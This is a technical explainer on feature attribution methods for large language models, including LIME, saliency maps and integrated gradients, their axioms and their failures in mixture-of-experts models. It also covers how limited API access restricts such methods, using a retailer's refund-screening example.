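# The limits of LIME, integrated gradients and other post-hoc explanation methods for large language models

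## What post-hoc explanations need from a model

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's output after the fact, using a procedure separate from the one that produced it. Most well-known procedures perform feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers designed them in the 2010s for classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a few fixed classes. Many companies now do the same sorting by sending written instructions, called a prompt, to a large language model through a provider's application programming interface (API), and they pay for each request. The older methods are poorly suited to this arrangement.

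Suppose a retailer uses a language model to screen refund complaints. The prompt contains the refund policy, the complaint and an instruction to answer ACCEPT or REJECT. One customer writes: "I bought the kettle on 3 March. It stopped heating after two weeks. I no longer have the receipt. I would like my money back." The model outputs REJECT. The customer appeals, and the retailer wants to know which sentence led to the rejection.

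A feature attribution would give each of the four sentences a score. The sentence about the receipt might get 0.6, the sentence about the fault −0.1 and the other two close to zero. A positive score means that the sentence pushed the model towards rejection, and a negative score means that it pushed against rejection. The piece of input that receives one score is called the unit. Here it is a sentence, but it could be a single word or a field in a customer record. The retailer has to choose the unit before running any method, and the choice affects the explanation. Scores for every word of a long complaint, for example, would be harder to use in an appeal than scores for its sentences.

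### The classifier setting

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which queries a model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the results. The paper defines explaining a prediction as showing a person, in words or pictures, how the components of an input relate to the model's prediction. In its first example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as contributing to the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge.

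They also showed why such a list is useful. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of them were in the atheism class. Anyone who looked only at the accuracy would have trusted the classifier. The retailer has the same worry, since a screening model can agree with staff on most complaints and still reject others because of an irrelevant phrase.

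In the 2016 paper, the model is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, a list of numbers of fixed length, and returns one number *f*(*x*), the probability that *x* belongs to a given class. With several classes, the user explains each one separately. This definition is much of the reason classifiers are convenient to explain. Because the output is a number, a word's contribution is simply how much of that number is due to the word. The same input also always gives the same number.

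Calls to the model could also be very fast. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds to run 5,000 altered inputs through a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees (1,000 in this case). But even then, the time depended heavily on the model, and a single explanation for Inception, a neural network for images, took about ten minutes.

### Tokens and token-by-token generation

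A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, the reference for developers who use Google's Gemini models, the rule of thumb is four characters to a token, or 60 to 80 words to 100 tokens. The model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, its embedding. From the whole sequence it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the prompt plus everything generated so far. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, given a prompt *x*, is therefore a product:

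P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

This process does not produce a class score. Because the retailer's prompt asks for a single word, the probability of REJECT can stand in for *f*(*x*). If the prompt asked for a letter to the customer instead, there would be no obvious number to explain.

Chance also enters when the software picks a token. Developers have usually controlled this with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. Google Cloud warns that responses can still vary slightly at zero. At higher settings, the same borderline complaint can come back as REJECT on one run and ACCEPT on another.

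Many current models also generate reasoning text before the answer, so the answer depends on that text as well as on the prompt. By the time the model reaches the word REJECT, the reasoning may already have determined the answer. If so, the probability of REJECT will be close to 1, however doubtful the case was at the start.

### Three levels of access

Which explanation methods a user can run depends on their access to the model. A user with full access has the model's weights and can read its internal values and compute gradients, the rates at which an output score changes as each input number changes. Saliency maps and integrated gradients, the two best-known gradient methods, require full access. Anyone with sufficient hardware has this access to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights.

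With log-probability access, the user can't see the model's internals but receives the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to tokens. If REJECT had a probability of 0.92, the API returns about −0.083, and exponentiating that number recovers the probability. A single call therefore yields something very like a classifier's score.

Text-only access means the user sends a prompt and receives only text. The retailer can still estimate the probability of REJECT by sending the same complaint repeatedly and counting how often the model returns REJECT. This is slow. At a true probability of 0.92, it takes about 180 calls to bring the standard error down to two percentage points, and the retailer would have to repeat them for every altered version of the complaint.

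Commercial APIs offer the second or third level, and in late 2026 the third is more common for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the developer guide to the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, requires developers to remove the log-probability and temperature parameters from their requests unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before answering, is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so both return only text. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, so the retailer could get log-probabilities from those three by switching reasoning off. But if it normally screens complaints with reasoning on, it would be explaining a different set-up from the one that rejected the kettle.

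A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traced the restriction on reasoning models back to o1-preview, the company's first model of that kind. Even when the API accepts a request for log-probabilities, it does not always return them. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and received the log-probability of the token that the model had produced. When they also asked for two or more alternative tokens, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error, though one participant later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. The alternatives matter for attribution because, once an altered complaint changes the answer to ACCEPT, the probability of REJECT appears only among them.

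Anthropic's Claude models accept requests in OpenAI's format through a compatibility layer. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores both log-probability parameters and always leaves the corresponding response field empty. Anthropic directs developers to its native API for several other missing features, but not for log-probabilities. Counting repeated answers is also awkward, because the layer returns exactly one answer per request, and Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any temperature below 1, so the user cannot reduce the randomness.

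Google has moved from offering log-probabilities to withdrawing them. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* introduced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, and told developers that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box". That claim was overstated, because log-probabilities show how likely each output token was but not which part of the input made it likely. Google Cloud still documents the two parameters for requesting them, with up to 20 candidate tokens per step, but does not list the models that support them.

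Developers have had to rely on one another to find out which Gemini models return log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. According to the reply, this was intended, and log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". In a second thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that a request to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then began to fail with an explicit error. The reference gives new rules for Gemini 4's reasoning settings but none for log-probabilities, so developers have to test whether the model returns them.

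Providers have removed other controls too. According to the July 2026 release notes for Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom temperatures and reject any request that ends with a turn written on the model's behalf. Developers had used such turns to start the answer ("The decision is") so that the next token would be the verdict they wanted to measure.

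### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the retailer does obtain four scores for the kettle complaint, and the receipt scores highest. Staff will probably agree, since most refund policies ask for a receipt. Their agreement shows that the explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on large models, makes the same distinction, noting that an explanation can seem logical and coherent to its audience whether or not it matches the model's actual process. If the phrase "my money back" really led to the rejection, an explanation that named the receipt would be plausible but unfaithful.

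Researchers therefore measure plausibility and faithfulness differently. They measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with human judgement. In HateExplain, one of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues describe, annotators highlight the words that justify their own decision about a text, and researchers then measure how much a method's top-scored words overlap with the highlights. This comparison doesn't measure faithfulness, because the annotators never looked at the model.

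The usual check of faithfulness is the deletion test. It removes the highest-scored units from the input, runs the model again and measures how far the output changes. With invented numbers for the kettle complaint:

- Full complaint: probability of REJECT = 0.92
- Without "I no longer have the receipt.": probability of REJECT = 0.31

The fall of 0.61 supports the claim that the receipt mattered. The support would be weaker if deleting the sentence about the purchase date had produced a similar fall, so a careful tester also removes low-scored sentences. Leave-one-out scores each unit by the change in output when that unit alone is removed. For a single sentence, this is the same calculation as the deletion test, so the test can't independently check leave-one-out scores.

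Yang and colleagues list several versions of the test. Comprehensiveness is the change in the probability of the predicted class when the tester removes the supposedly important text, as in the kettle example. Sufficiency is how well that text supports the prediction on its own. Two other measures are based on whether the decision flips. The first is the fraction of the important tokens the tester must remove to flip the decision, and a lower fraction means a more faithful explanation. The second is how often removing the single most influential token flips it.

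Measuring comprehensiveness requires access to the model's probabilities, whereas a flip is visible from the answer alone. A retailer with text-only access can see REJECT change to ACCEPT, but it cannot see in a single call that the probability has dropped from 0.92 to 0.55. Deleting one sentence may more often cause a drop like this than a flip. The measures can also disagree. Yang and colleagues cite work in which the explanations that did best on the fraction of tokens needed for a flip could do worst on sufficiency. Passing one deletion test is some evidence of faithfulness, but fairly weak evidence if the tester chose the measure after seeing the results.

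### The claim about prompted models

Each of these checks, like every attribution method that alters the input, requires calls to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the retailer's policy and the complaint total 1,000 tokens, the input costs one cent per call. That is trivial for screening a complaint once, but it becomes a real expense when a method needs thousands of altered copies to explain one decision. Gradient methods need far fewer runs of the model, but they require a level of access that API calls don't provide.

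Surveys of explanation methods from 2023 on have concluded in general terms that LIME requires too many model calls to be practical on prompted models, and that users cannot run gradient methods on them. The first claim depends on how many calls an explanation needs, and the second on whether the user must explain the closed model itself or can work with one whose weights are public.

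## Saliency maps and integrated gradients, and why an API cannot supply them

Gradient methods score the parts of an input using gradients, the rates at which the output score changes with each input number. Unlike the deletion test, they remove nothing from the input.

A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative. Running the network from input to output is called the forward pass. Software can then work backwards from the score to the input and compute the score's derivative with respect to every input number at once. Developers also use this backward pass, or backpropagation, to train networks, so every common neural network library includes it.

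### The saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the backward pass to find the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes and gave each class *c* a score *S*_c(*I*) for an image *I*. They began with a case in which importance is easy to define, a linear model:

*S*_c(*I*) = *w* · *I* + *b*

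Here *I* is the list of pixel values, *w* holds one weight per pixel and *b* is a constant. Changing a pixel with a large weight changes the score a lot, so the size of the weight measures the pixel's importance.

A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image *I*₀ a linear function approximates it well. The first-order Taylor expansion gives that function:

*S*_c(*I*) ≈ *S*_c(*I*₀) + *w* · (*I* − *I*₀), where *w* = ∂*S*_c/∂*I* at *I*₀

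Collecting the constant terms into *b* restores the linear form above. The weights *w* are now the derivatives of the class score at *I*₀, so each image has its own set, and a single backward pass computes them all. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and therefore three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues made a saliency map by plotting the largest of the three magnitudes at each pixel's position.

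They tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects, although the network had learned only from image labels, not object positions. Their error rate was 46.4%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right. The winner of the same competition, whose method learned from object positions, had an error rate of 29.9%. The maps clearly contain information about where the object is. But this test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because a network may also rely on the background.

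Simonyan and colleagues also described the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. The retailer, however, wants to know how much the presence of the sentence about the receipt contributed, and the effect of slightly changing that sentence may be a poor guide to this.

### Where the gradient is flat

A one-variable example in Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, shows how far apart the two can be. It uses the ReLU, a standard component of neural networks that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise:

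*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

As *x* grows from 0 to 1, the function rises from 0 to 1, and from there on it stays at 1. Let the input be 2 and let the baseline, the reference input that stands for "nothing there", be 0:

- At the baseline, *f*(0) = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0.
- At the input, *f*(2) = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1.
- The gradient at the input is 0, because the function is flat there.

Since *x* is the only input, it must account for the whole rise from 0 to 1, yet its gradient is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input value, a common variant, also gives 0.

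A language model's probabilities flatten in a similar way. If REJECT and ACCEPT are the only possible answers, the probability *p* of REJECT depends on the gap between the raw scores of the two tokens, and its slope with respect to that gap is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.07 when *p* is 0.92 and 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. This flattening does limited harm because it shrinks every gradient by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the sentences unchanged. The user can also avoid it by explaining the raw score, as Simonyan and colleagues did. Flat regions inside the network are more serious because they can erase the contribution of some inputs and leave others intact.

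### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. For a model *F*, an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, the integrated gradient of input number *i* is:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is how much the *i*th number in the input changes from its baseline value.

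In the ReLU example, the line is *x* = 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line, where *x* is below 1, and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which matches the rise in the output.

For a real network, the software replaces the integral with an average over *m* evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(*x*) ≈ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × (1/*m*) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂*F*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ

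Each point requires one gradient call (one forward and one backward pass). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. In the ReLU example, 20 points give 0.9 and 300 points give 0.993, if the software follows the usual convention and sets the ReLU's gradient to 0 at the corner. The attributions should add up to the change in the output, so a user can detect such an error without knowing the correct attribution for each input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this and adding points if the total is off.

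### The axioms

They justified the method with axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have, because they could find no experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the effects of feeding the model unnatural inputs. Four of the axioms are central.

**Completeness** means that the attributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. Each small step along the line changes *F* by the sum, over all input numbers, of gradient times distance moved. Adding up these terms over all the steps gives the attribution for one input number, and adding up the attributions for all input numbers gives the total change in *F*, so integrated gradients satisfy completeness.

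**Sensitivity** requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one number and their scores differ, that number receives a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the ReLU example. Integrated gradients satisfy it because every unchanged number has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0 and so receives zero attribution, which by completeness leaves the whole difference in scores to the number that changed. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires zero attribution for any input the function does not depend on.

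**Implementation invariance** means that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. Two training runs can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, and an explanation of the function should not depend on which run produced it. Gradients meet this requirement automatically. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass contributions back through the network layer by layer, fail to meet it because they replace derivatives with differences over finite steps, for which the chain rule does not hold.

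**Linearity** requires that if the retailer averaged the scores of two screening models, the attributions for the average would equal the average of the two models' attributions.

None of these axioms determines the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of the function *x*₁ × *x*₂ at the input (1, 1). Each variable receives 1/2 with the baseline (0, 0), but *x*₁ receives 0 and *x*₂ receives 1 with the baseline (1, 0). Both pairs add up to 1, as completeness requires, but they compare the input with different baselines. A report of integrated gradients that omits the baseline therefore leaves out part of the result.

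### The corrected uniqueness claims

Sundararajan and colleagues also made two stronger claims. The first was that only path methods, which add up gradients along a straight or curved path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and dummy. The second was that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable inputs with equal values receive equal attributions. Later work found counterexamples to both claims.

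The claim about path methods relied on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants. In that setting, the cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody's share is negative. A network's score can fall as an input grows, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the argument fails because of this difference. The theorem covers only averages over monotone paths, along which no input reverses direction, but once attributions can be negative, a path that doubles back also satisfies the axioms.

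Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom that if the score never falls on the way from the baseline to the input, no attribution may be negative. Only averages over monotone paths satisfy the expanded set of axioms. They left open whether a method that uses no paths could satisfy the original ones.

The symmetry claim failed because symmetry restricts a method only when the two interchangeable inputs have equal values at both ends of the path. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, constructed a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a curve in others. They called this counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up the straight line. They also proved that completeness holds for networks with ReLUs if the function's slope has an upper limit and its gradient exists at almost every point on the path.

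Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then established uniqueness more rigorously. One of their results shows that integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies symmetry and also keeps attributions the same when the user changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Even so, in the preprint of the paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) thought it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.

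These corrections do not change the formula or its completeness. But they mean the retailer could not tell a customer that integrated gradients are the only legitimate way to divide responsibility among the sentences, because that depends on which axioms one accepts.

### From pixels to tokens

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a token cannot change by a small amount, since no token lies a hundredth of the way from "receipt" to "invoice". Inside the model, however, the numbers in a token's embedding can vary continuously, so gradient methods for text differentiate the score with respect to the embeddings, as *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The software toolkit Captum makes this calculation easy to run on transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

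This produces far more numbers than anyone wants to read. If each embedding holds 4,096 numbers, each token has 4,096 attributions. With integrated gradients, the user adds them up:

score of token *t* = IGₜ,₁ + IGₜ,₂ + … + IGₜ,₄₀₉₆

Adding up a token's integrated gradients values preserves completeness, and adding up the token scores in a sentence gives a score for the sentence. For a saliency map, the user can sum the magnitudes of the gradients, but the sum doesn't show whether a token pushed towards rejection or against it. Multiplying each gradient by the corresponding embedding value before summing keeps the sign.

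Choosing a baseline takes more thought for text than for images. A black image is a valid image, but the usual baseline for text, an embedding of all zeros, typically corresponds to no token. Sundararajan and colleagues defended it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit. They applied it to a network that predicted what kind of answer a question called for. The phrase "how many" scored highly for numerical answers, as expected, but the name "charles" scored highly for yes/no answers, which revealed an accidental pattern in what the network had learned. For the translation network, they set every embedding to zero except the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

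The retailer could do something similar by keeping the policy and the instructions unchanged and setting only the complaint to zero. The policy would then score zero, because its embeddings would not move. Suppose the probability of REJECT is 0.92 for the full prompt and 0.40 for the baseline. The four sentence scores must add up to 0.52, for example:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| I bought the kettle on 3 March. | 0.03 |
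| It stopped heating after two weeks. | −0.10 |
| I no longer have the receipt. | 0.60 |
| I would like my money back. | −0.01 |
| Total | 0.52 |

### What the API leaves out

To produce that table, the retailer would need to feed embeddings into the model and get gradients back. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its main interfaces, shows that the interface allows neither. OpenAI still uses this interface to offer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

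On the input side, a request can contain text, images, audio or files, but not embeddings. The provider's software splits the text into tokens and looks up their embeddings in a table that the customer never sees. Integrated gradients need the score at points between the baseline and the prompt. Those points are blends of embeddings that match no actual text, so the retailer cannot send them.

An API runs the model forward and returns the text it generates. Computing a gradient also takes a backward pass, which requires the model's weights and the intermediate values of the forward pass, and both stay on the provider's servers. No request parameter returns a gradient. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that proprietary APIs also withhold attention weights, which some attribution methods use. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov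 and Goru (2026) treat the lack of gradients as a fixed constraint and compute their attributions on a smaller open model instead.

Log-probabilities do not let the retailer estimate these derivatives accurately. They give the value of *F* at the prompt, and one can estimate a derivative from such values by changing an input number by a small amount *h* and dividing the change in *F* by *h*. But the estimate approaches the derivative only as *h* shrinks towards zero, and the retailer, who can send only text, cannot make *h* small.

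Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, defined a token's sensitivity as the change in the model's output distribution divided by the size of the change to the token, in the limit as the change to the token approaches zero. Without access to embeddings, that limit does not exist. The smallest available change is to replace the token with its nearest neighbour, such as "receipt" with "invoice". Rauba and colleagues built their method on such replacements. It is a perturbation method because each comparison, though informative, measures the effect of one particular substitution.

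The retailer also could not reconstruct the gradient from many substitutions, because it would need to know the embedding of every replacement, and jumps between whole words are usually too large for the Taylor expansion to hold. If the jumps were small enough, the change in *F* from each replacement would give one weighted sum of the token's 4,096 derivatives, and 4,096 suitably different replacements would in principle give enough equations to solve for all of them.

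### The cost of finite differences

Suppose a provider did accept embeddings and return log-probabilities, but still ran no backward pass. The retailer could then change one embedding number at a time and estimate each derivative by finite differences:

∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ (*F*(*x* with *h* added to *x*ᵢ) − *F*(*x*)) / *h*

A prompt of 500 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token has 500 × 4,096 = 2,048,000 input numbers. Estimating the derivative for each one takes a separate call, plus one call for the unchanged prompt. At GPT-6 Astra's input price, a 500-token call costs half a cent, so one saliency map would cost about $10,240. A backward pass gives the same derivatives with roughly as much computation as two more forward passes.

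That figure is for the complete gradient, and a user who wants only signed scores needs far fewer calls. A token's score is the sum of its 4,096 gradients, each multiplied by the difference between the corresponding number in the embedding and its baseline value. This sum is the rate at which *F* changes as the whole embedding moves along the line from its baseline, so one extra call can estimate it. One extra call can also estimate the rate of change when all the tokens of a sentence move together.

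| What the user estimates | Extra calls per point | Extra calls for 20 points | Extra calls for 300 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every derivative | 2,048,000 | 40,960,000 | 614,400,000 |
| One integrated-gradients score per token | 500 | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| One score for each of four sentences | 4 | 80 | 1,200 |

Sentence scores from 20 points would take 100 calls and cost about 50 cents, even with one more call per point for the unmoved embeddings. The decisive obstacle to sentence scores is therefore that the API does not accept embeddings, rather than the number of calls. Even if it did, small variations between identical requests could be larger than the tiny differences between neighbouring calls.

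### A restriction that providers choose

A prompted language model is differentiable with respect to its embeddings, just like a classifier trained for a single task, so prompting causes none of these obstacles. The provider has the weights, so it could run integrated gradients on a customer's prompt and return one score per sentence. With 20 to 300 points, this would take roughly as much computation as 60 to 900 forward passes over the prompt, because each point needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. That is a lot of computation for every complaint but manageable for the few that customers appeal.

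Providers probably have reasons to withhold full gradients, which could help outsiders imitate a model or design inputs that manipulate it. Scores for four sentences would reveal much less. A provider could therefore offer attributions without publishing its weights, but customers would have to trust it to compute the attributions correctly.

The retailer would also avoid this restriction if it screened complaints with an open-weight model on its own hardware. It could then compute saliency maps and integrated gradients for the model that rejected the kettle complaint, and test whether the scores are faithful.

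## What gradient methods show when the weights are available

Software already exists for explaining an open-weight model's answers. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* documents one class that runs gradient methods on generated text and another for methods that alter the input. The gradient class computes attributions for the log-probability of each generated token and of the whole answer. Even with full access to the weights, the scores depend on choices that the formula leaves open, and on some models they do not add up as they should.

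### Baselines and paths for text

Integrated gradients follow a straight line that starts at a baseline. For text, a common baseline is the embedding of "pad", the token that fills short inputs up to a fixed length. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objected that models learn nothing about "pad" in training, so its embedding could lie close to some words and far from others. If it were close to "receipt", that word's embedding would hardly change along the path, and the word could score low however much it mattered. Enguehard proposed using "mask" instead, a token that replaces random words during the training of models such as BERT. Ideally, its embedding is no closer to one word than to another.

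The choice of baseline had a large effect. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) used "pad" to explain how DistilBERT, a small language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated gradients reached an average comprehensiveness, or fall in probability, of 0.248. Enguehard followed the same set-up with "mask" and got 0.445. Multiplying each gradient by its embedding, which needs no baseline, scored 0.112 in both experiments, so the baseline probably explains most of the difference. But the retailer may not benefit, because generative models such as GPT-2 have no "mask" token, and Enguehard uses "pad" for them instead.

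Sanyal and Ren were concerned with the line itself. Its intermediate points match no token, and a model trained only on the embeddings of real tokens may behave oddly there. They measured the problem as the average distance from the *m* points on a word's path to the nearest word in the vocabulary *V*:

word-approximation error = (1/*m*) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ min over *v* in *V* of ‖*w*ᵏ − *v*‖

Discretized Integrated Gradients replaces the straight line of integrated gradients with a path that stays nearer to real words. At each step, it picks an anchor from the current word's nearest neighbours, adjusts any values in the anchor's embedding that would break a steady progression from the word to the baseline, and uses the result as the next point. On DistilBERT, this reduced the average distance to real words from 0.344 to about 0.23. Across three models and three datasets, the method beat plain integrated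 gradients and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations.

That advantage disappeared with the better baseline. In Enguehard's results with "mask", plain integrated gradients beat the discretized version in 26 of 27 comparisons (three models, three datasets and three measures). The weak baseline had probably done more damage than the unnatural points on the line. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, later tried another curved path near real words and reported better results on almost all their measures, so it is still unclear whether such paths help.

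Enguehard saw a different problem with the straight line, which moves all the words at once. Halfway along, the model receives a blend of the whole complaint, and that blend may have a different meaning. Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore moves one word at a time from "mask" to its real embedding while every other word stays in place. It beat plain integrated gradients in 23 of the 27 comparisons, but it needs a separate path for every word. With BERT, explaining 2,000 long film reviews took about five days on one graphics card.

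Much of that computation is unnecessary. Completeness holds for each word separately, so if *j* runs over the numbers in the embedding of word *i*:

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* with word *i* masked)

The right-hand side is the leave-one-out score with the word masked instead of deleted, so it needs one extra forward pass and no gradient. Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common factor, which doesn't change their order. Apart from numerical error, the variant that did best in these tests therefore ranks words exactly as a perturbation method would, and a user without gradients could compute the same ranking.

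### Why completeness fails in mixture-of-experts models

The models in those experiments send every token through the same network. Many of the largest open-weight models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts. A component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. The scores also determine how much weight each chosen expert gets. These weights vary smoothly with the input, but each expert is either used or skipped.

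*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested integrated gradients on one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B. For 60 questions from a public dataset, it explained the raw score of each generated token, with a baseline of zeros. The residual is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in the score, as a percentage of that change. It would be zero if completeness held exactly.

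When the router chose experts again at each point on the path, the median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. Sundararajan and colleagues had usually come within 5% with similar numbers of steps. Nguyen then froze the routing so that every point used the experts chosen for the real input. This reduced the median residual to 37% at 50 steps and 17% at 200. Freezing lowered the residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200.

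A small example shows why the switching causes the gap. Suppose a model with one input uses expert A below 0.5, where *F*(*x*) = *x*, and expert B from 0.5 upwards, where *F*(*x*) = *x* + 1. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1:

- The score rises from 0 to 2.
- The gradient is 1 on both sides of the switch, so the attribution is 1.
- The residual is 1, or 50% of the change.

The missing half comes from the jump at 0.5, which happens at a single point and contributes nothing to any gradient, so adding steps cannot recover it. The jump also violates the limit on slope that Lerma and Lucas's proof of completeness requires.

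If the software keeps expert B for the whole path, the score rises from 1 to 2 and the attribution of 1 is complete. But that attribution accounts for a rise of 1 instead of 2, leaving out whatever the change of expert contributed. If the sentence about the receipt affected the kettle decision mainly by sending tokens to different experts, attributions with frozen routing could understate the sentence's effect.

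Nguyen checked the code on a linear model, where it matched the exact attributions to within a relative error of 10⁻⁵, so a bug is unlikely to be the cause. Smaller trials on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B also gave large, erratic residuals with fresh routing. Freezing the routing changed the residuals substantially but did not make them small and stable.

The rankings were still useful. Nguyen ran a deletion test and an insertion test, which restores the top-scored tokens first. The integrated gradients ranking beat random orderings on 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. Beating a random order is a low standard, but scores unrelated to the model's behaviour would not have met it so often. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with the quality of the ranking (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). With a model like this, the retailer would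 have some reason to trust that the receipt ranked first, but not much to justify telling the customer that the receipt accounted for 0.60 of a total change of 0.52.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even when the scores add up, a user may not be able to answer their question from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result about this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). The result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

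Suppose a user wants to know how a model responds when one feature changes by up to δ and the others stay fixed. The score might rise with the feature, for example, or it might fall. The user looks at the attributions and picks one of these two behaviours. Specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising the second, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem gives a limit for any complete and linear method and any way of reading its scores:

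specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the model achieves equality. The attributions therefore offer no better guarantee than guessing.

Two models with a single feature show how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1:

- Model A is *F*(*x*) = *x*/2, which rises everywhere.
- Model B rises steadily from 0 to 0.7 at *x* = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1 and reaches 0.5 at *x* = 1.

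Both scores change by 0.5 between the baseline and the input, so every complete method gives *x* an attribution of 0.5 in both models. But a small increase in *x* raises model A's score and lowers model B's. The construction extends to many features because linearity allows such functions to be added together without changing their attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, some model has both.

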